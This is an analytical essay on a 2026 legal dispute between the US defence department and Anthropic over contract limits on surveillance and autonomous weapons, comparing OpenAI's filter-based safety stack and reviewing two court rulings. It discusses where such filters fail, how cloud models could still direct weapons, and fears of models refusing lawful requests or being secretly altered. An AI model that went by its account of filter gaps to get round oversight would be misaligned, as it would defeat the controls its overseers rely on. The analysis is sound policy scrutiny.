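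The filters would be least effective where a breach depends on facts outside the request. An analyst might upload a list of phone locations and ask which phones visited a certain building. The text might not show whether the phones belong to Americans or where the data came from. An engineer with a security clearance could ask, but the analyst might not answer. An engineer who discovered a breach could not lawfully describe classified work to a journalist, and OpenAI might struggle to prove its case in open court.

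The wording of the additions also leaves a gap. They forbid "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance, but one of Amodei's concerns was that a model might collect more about Americans than its user intended. If an analyst asked about a foreign company and the model also assembled files on the company's American customers, the department could say it had not broken the promise.

OpenAI says its limits would survive a change in the law because the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules as they exist today. The published text only partly supports this. It gives the date of the directive on autonomous weapons, 25 January 2023, which suggests that the 2023 version applies, but it does not date the other rules in the same way. The main permission refers to "applicable law", which a court could take to mean whatever law applies when the department uses the system. Unpublished parts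 of the contract may be clearer.

Jessica Tillipman, the procurement specialist, asks whether the safety stack or the permission for all lawful purposes prevails if the safety stack blocks a lawful use. Suppose a filter stops an officer from using the model to rank targets for a lawful airstrike. The department could argue that it had paid for all lawful purposes. OpenAI could reply that it had agreed to supply a system with its safety stack, and that the contract mentions "well-established safety and oversight protocols". The published clauses do not settle which argument would prevail.

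If the permission prevails over the safety stack, OpenAI must open its lock whenever the department asks for something lawful, so the lock would mainly guard against unlawful uses and careless staff. If the safety stack prevails, OpenAI has the kind of veto that Hegseth said no vendor would ever hold. Both sides may have preferred to leave the question open because that let them sign, but a dispute could then arise in the middle of an operation.

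### Does a cloud-only model rule out autonomous weapons?

OpenAI says its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons because such weapons would need a model running on the device itself. This is partly reasonable, since a drone that depends on a distant data centre becomes useless if the enemy jams its connection, and the model's reply may come too late to hit a moving target. Large models also need more computing power than most weapons can carry.

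A weapon doesn't need to carry the model that directs it. A model in a data centre could analyse satellite images, choose a target and send the coordinates to a missile battery through other software. If nobody had to approve the launch, this would fit the appeals court's description of lethal autonomous warfare. A cloud-only rule therefore excludes autonomous weapons that have to work without a connection, such as small drones near a front line, but not those directed from a data centre.

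OpenAI's filters and contract have to cover the rest. A filter might detect a request to choose targets, but it cannot determine whether a person will review the answer before anyone fires. The contract forbids using the model to direct weapons independently only where some rule requires human control. The 2023 directive requires testing and appropriate human judgement over the use of force, but it does not ban autonomous weapons, and a person need not approve every shot. If the department decided that its policy allowed a certain autonomous weapon, the published clause would probably allow it too. Anthropic's ban would have prohibited it, although Anthropic could not have enforced the ban.

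In a memo to his staff on 27 February, which is in the court record and was later published by the news site The Information, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" and much of what OpenAI and the department said about it "straight up lies". He was writing about a competitor within hours of losing the department's business, before OpenAI had published its clauses or added to them. He had a point that the filters cannot see context. But "theater" is too strong for a system that can block requests and show the developer how people use its model, neither of which Anthropic could do. OpenAI seems better able than Anthropic to enforce its limits, though they forbid less.

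### The government's case

The government's main argument is that the president and Congress should decide how the military uses AI, because voters elect them and don't elect the heads of AI companies. If surveillance law has fallen behind the technology, Congress can change it for every agency and supplier at once, whereas a contract sets rules only for one company's customers, after negotiations the public may never see. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over the military's operational decisions.

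This argument is strongest in wartime. A commander who plans an operation around a model needs to know that it will work. If a contract bans "mass surveillance" without saying how many people must be watched for the ban to apply, officers may have to consult lawyers, or the supplier, while an enemy is moving. They may also avoid a lawful use because they fear a dispute. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the appeals court's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail.

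Joel Thayer, a lawyer at the America First Policy Institute who supported the government in the appeals court, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier that becomes critical to military missions and then "reserves control" over lawful uses. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called an early court win in April "a resounding victory for military readiness", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*.

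The argument for elected control justifies refusing to sign Anthropic's contract, but it does less to justify punishing the company, which had disclosed its limits from the start and offered to help its customer leave. If the department had many willing suppliers, as Hegseth said, it could avoid one supplier's veto by choosing another. The six-month transition, however, suggests that the department could not quickly do without Claude, and a supplier in that position has bargaining power even if it cannot switch anything off. At the same time, the department's plan to keep using Claude during those six months makes it harder to believe that it expected sabotage.

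Michael's fear of a sudden shutdown also applies more to OpenAI's product than to Claude Gov. OpenAI runs and updates its own filters, so it could more easily interrupt an operation, whether deliberately or through a false alarm.

### The California ruling

On 9 March, Anthropic sued in California to challenge the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and one of the two designations. Judge Rita Lin suspended all three on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on 27 August.

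The US District Court for the Northern District of California first examined the alleged back door. The government's record contained no explanation of how Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation, and Anthropic had submitted unchallenged evidence that it could not. By the summer, the government had largely dropped the claim. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, one whose inner workings its users cannot examine. It argued that the department could no longer trust Anthropic, partly because the company might secretly change how a future model behaves before delivering it.

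Judge Lin concluded that the government was retaliating against Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's actions would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for those actions. The government could still have won by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

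The evidence of the government's motive was unusually explicit. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his announcement. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Nobody in the department had recorded any supply chain risk before the dispute became public, although the same two bans had been in place throughout an 18-month security vetting that Anthropic passed. Michael's email of 4 March and the government's later interest in Anthropic's Mythos model were also hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage.

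The government replied that it had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of anything the company said. The timing doesn't show which was the reason, because Amodei refused the term in the same public statement, on 26 February, that counted as the speech. The best evidence against the government is its own argument that it could not trust Anthropic not to secretly alter a future model, whatever the contract said. If that was its fear, Anthropic's acceptance of the term would not have removed the danger. Judge Lin treated this argument as a concession that the refusal alone did not explain the punishment.

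Judge Lin also found that Anthropic did not meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk, that the department had skipped required steps, and that Hegseth had no authority to stop military contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. Anthropic lost one claim, that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. Lin stressed that the department was free to choose its suppliers, and the ruling did not force it to buy Claude.

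### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The challenge to the other designation went directly to the D.C. Circuit, which refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the April decision, in which the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage how the department obtains AI during a war. On 25 September, the court ruled for the department by two votes to one.

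The law at issue defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, introduce unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation, so as to deny, disrupt or otherwise manipulate its use. Anthropic argued that this describes hostile acts, but Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, disagreed. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critique by a technology trade association, the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. A company can do both with good intentions. The majority held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", although it had no reason to doubt that Anthropic's intentions were noble.

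The majority did not think it was enough that Anthropic lacked a switch for models already in use, because the department would need new versions and Anthropic shapes each one through training. Bot Mutiny quotes the line that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The majority also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The dispute over the overseas operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

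This reasonably describes how Anthropic can influence its customers. A developer that cannot change a deployed model can still train the next version to refuse more requests, and the developer's contract suggests which requests those might be. But the department can test the new version before using it, and can keep the old one for a while if the new one refuses too much. Anthropic therefore has influence mainly when the department changes versions, rather than during a battle. A model may still behave differently in situations that nobody tested, but that is true of every supplier's models, as the government had conceded in California.

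Before excluding a supplier, the department also has to find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. One such measure might have been to let Anthropic keep some uses that did not involve sensitive operations. The majority held that Hegseth could choose "a clean break" rather than examine every use of Claude by every major contractor. It rejected the complaint about late notice because Anthropic had since seen the department's reasons, replied to them and lost. It agreed that Anthropic's public advocacy on AI safety was protected speech, but found that the department had acted because the company refused an essential contract term.

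### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen Henderson called the department's actions "spectacular overreach" when the court heard the case in May (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*). In her later dissent, she argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it. Because the law also lists sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions, she read the law as covering people who act deceptively and mean harm, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes.

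Henderson wrote that the majority's definition makes a contractor a definite manipulator, not just a possible one, if it is willing and able to enforce limits that the department finds unreasonable. She warned that any replacement for Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

OpenAI illustrates her point. Its filters can block a request while an officer is waiting for an answer, and it can change them at any time. On a plain reading of the majority's definitions, this is a clearer case of controlling a product to decline some uses than anything Anthropic could do to a deployed Claude Gov. Yet the department did not designate OpenAI. It may trust the company more, or think that the "all lawful purposes" clause gives it the right to have a block removed. Either way, OpenAI's safety from designation depends partly on the department's goodwill, and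 OpenAI would have to consider that before using its filters to refuse a lawful order.

Other critics focus on the majority's method. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while congressional records point to different threats. CCIA argues that the decision turns a protection against foreign spying into a way to coerce American contractors. CCIA has an interest in the case, since its members sell technology to the government and it supported Anthropic in court. But it may be right about the effect on suppliers, who will find it harder to tell which licence terms could get them excluded.

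### How both rulings can stand

Anthropic filed two cases because the department had invoked two laws, as Lawfare explains. The laws have similar definitions, but much of the outcome depended on a few words that differ between them.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose acts create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do to the product | Sabotage it, add malicious functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage it, add malicious functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
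| What happens to its use | Others surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise degrade" it | Others surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Who reviewed the designation | The federal court in California | The D.C. Circuit, which has exclusive jurisdiction |
| Result | Unlawful | Lawful |

An American company that openly states its terms is hard to describe as an adversary that subverts a system, but easier to describe as a person who manipulates a product if "manipulates" doesn't require a bad motive. Bot Mutiny reports that the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions under the narrower law.

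The two courts also reviewed different government actions. In practice, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it. It cannot enforce Hegseth's ban on unrelated business between those contractors and Anthropic, so a company that builds aircraft for the air force can still use Claude to manage its payroll. The president's order to the rest of the government also remains blocked.

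The rulings are harder to reconcile on free speech. Hegseth made both designations on the same day, after the same dispute and largely based on the same memo. Judge Lin found that he was punishing Anthropic for what it had said, while the D.C. Circuit found that he was responding to a rejected term. An official can have different motives for different actions, and the public order for a boycott looks much more like a punishment than the quieter decision to stop buying. But it would be strange if his motive depended on which law he cited.

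On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its petition that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and Anthropic could still lose if the court rehears the case.

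The case was still open in November. The government has also appealed Judge Lin's March order, and the appeals court in San Francisco paused that appeal at both sides' request until the decision in Washington. Until a higher court rules otherwise, the department can exclude a supplier for insisting on a limit, even one the supplier has no technical means to enforce.
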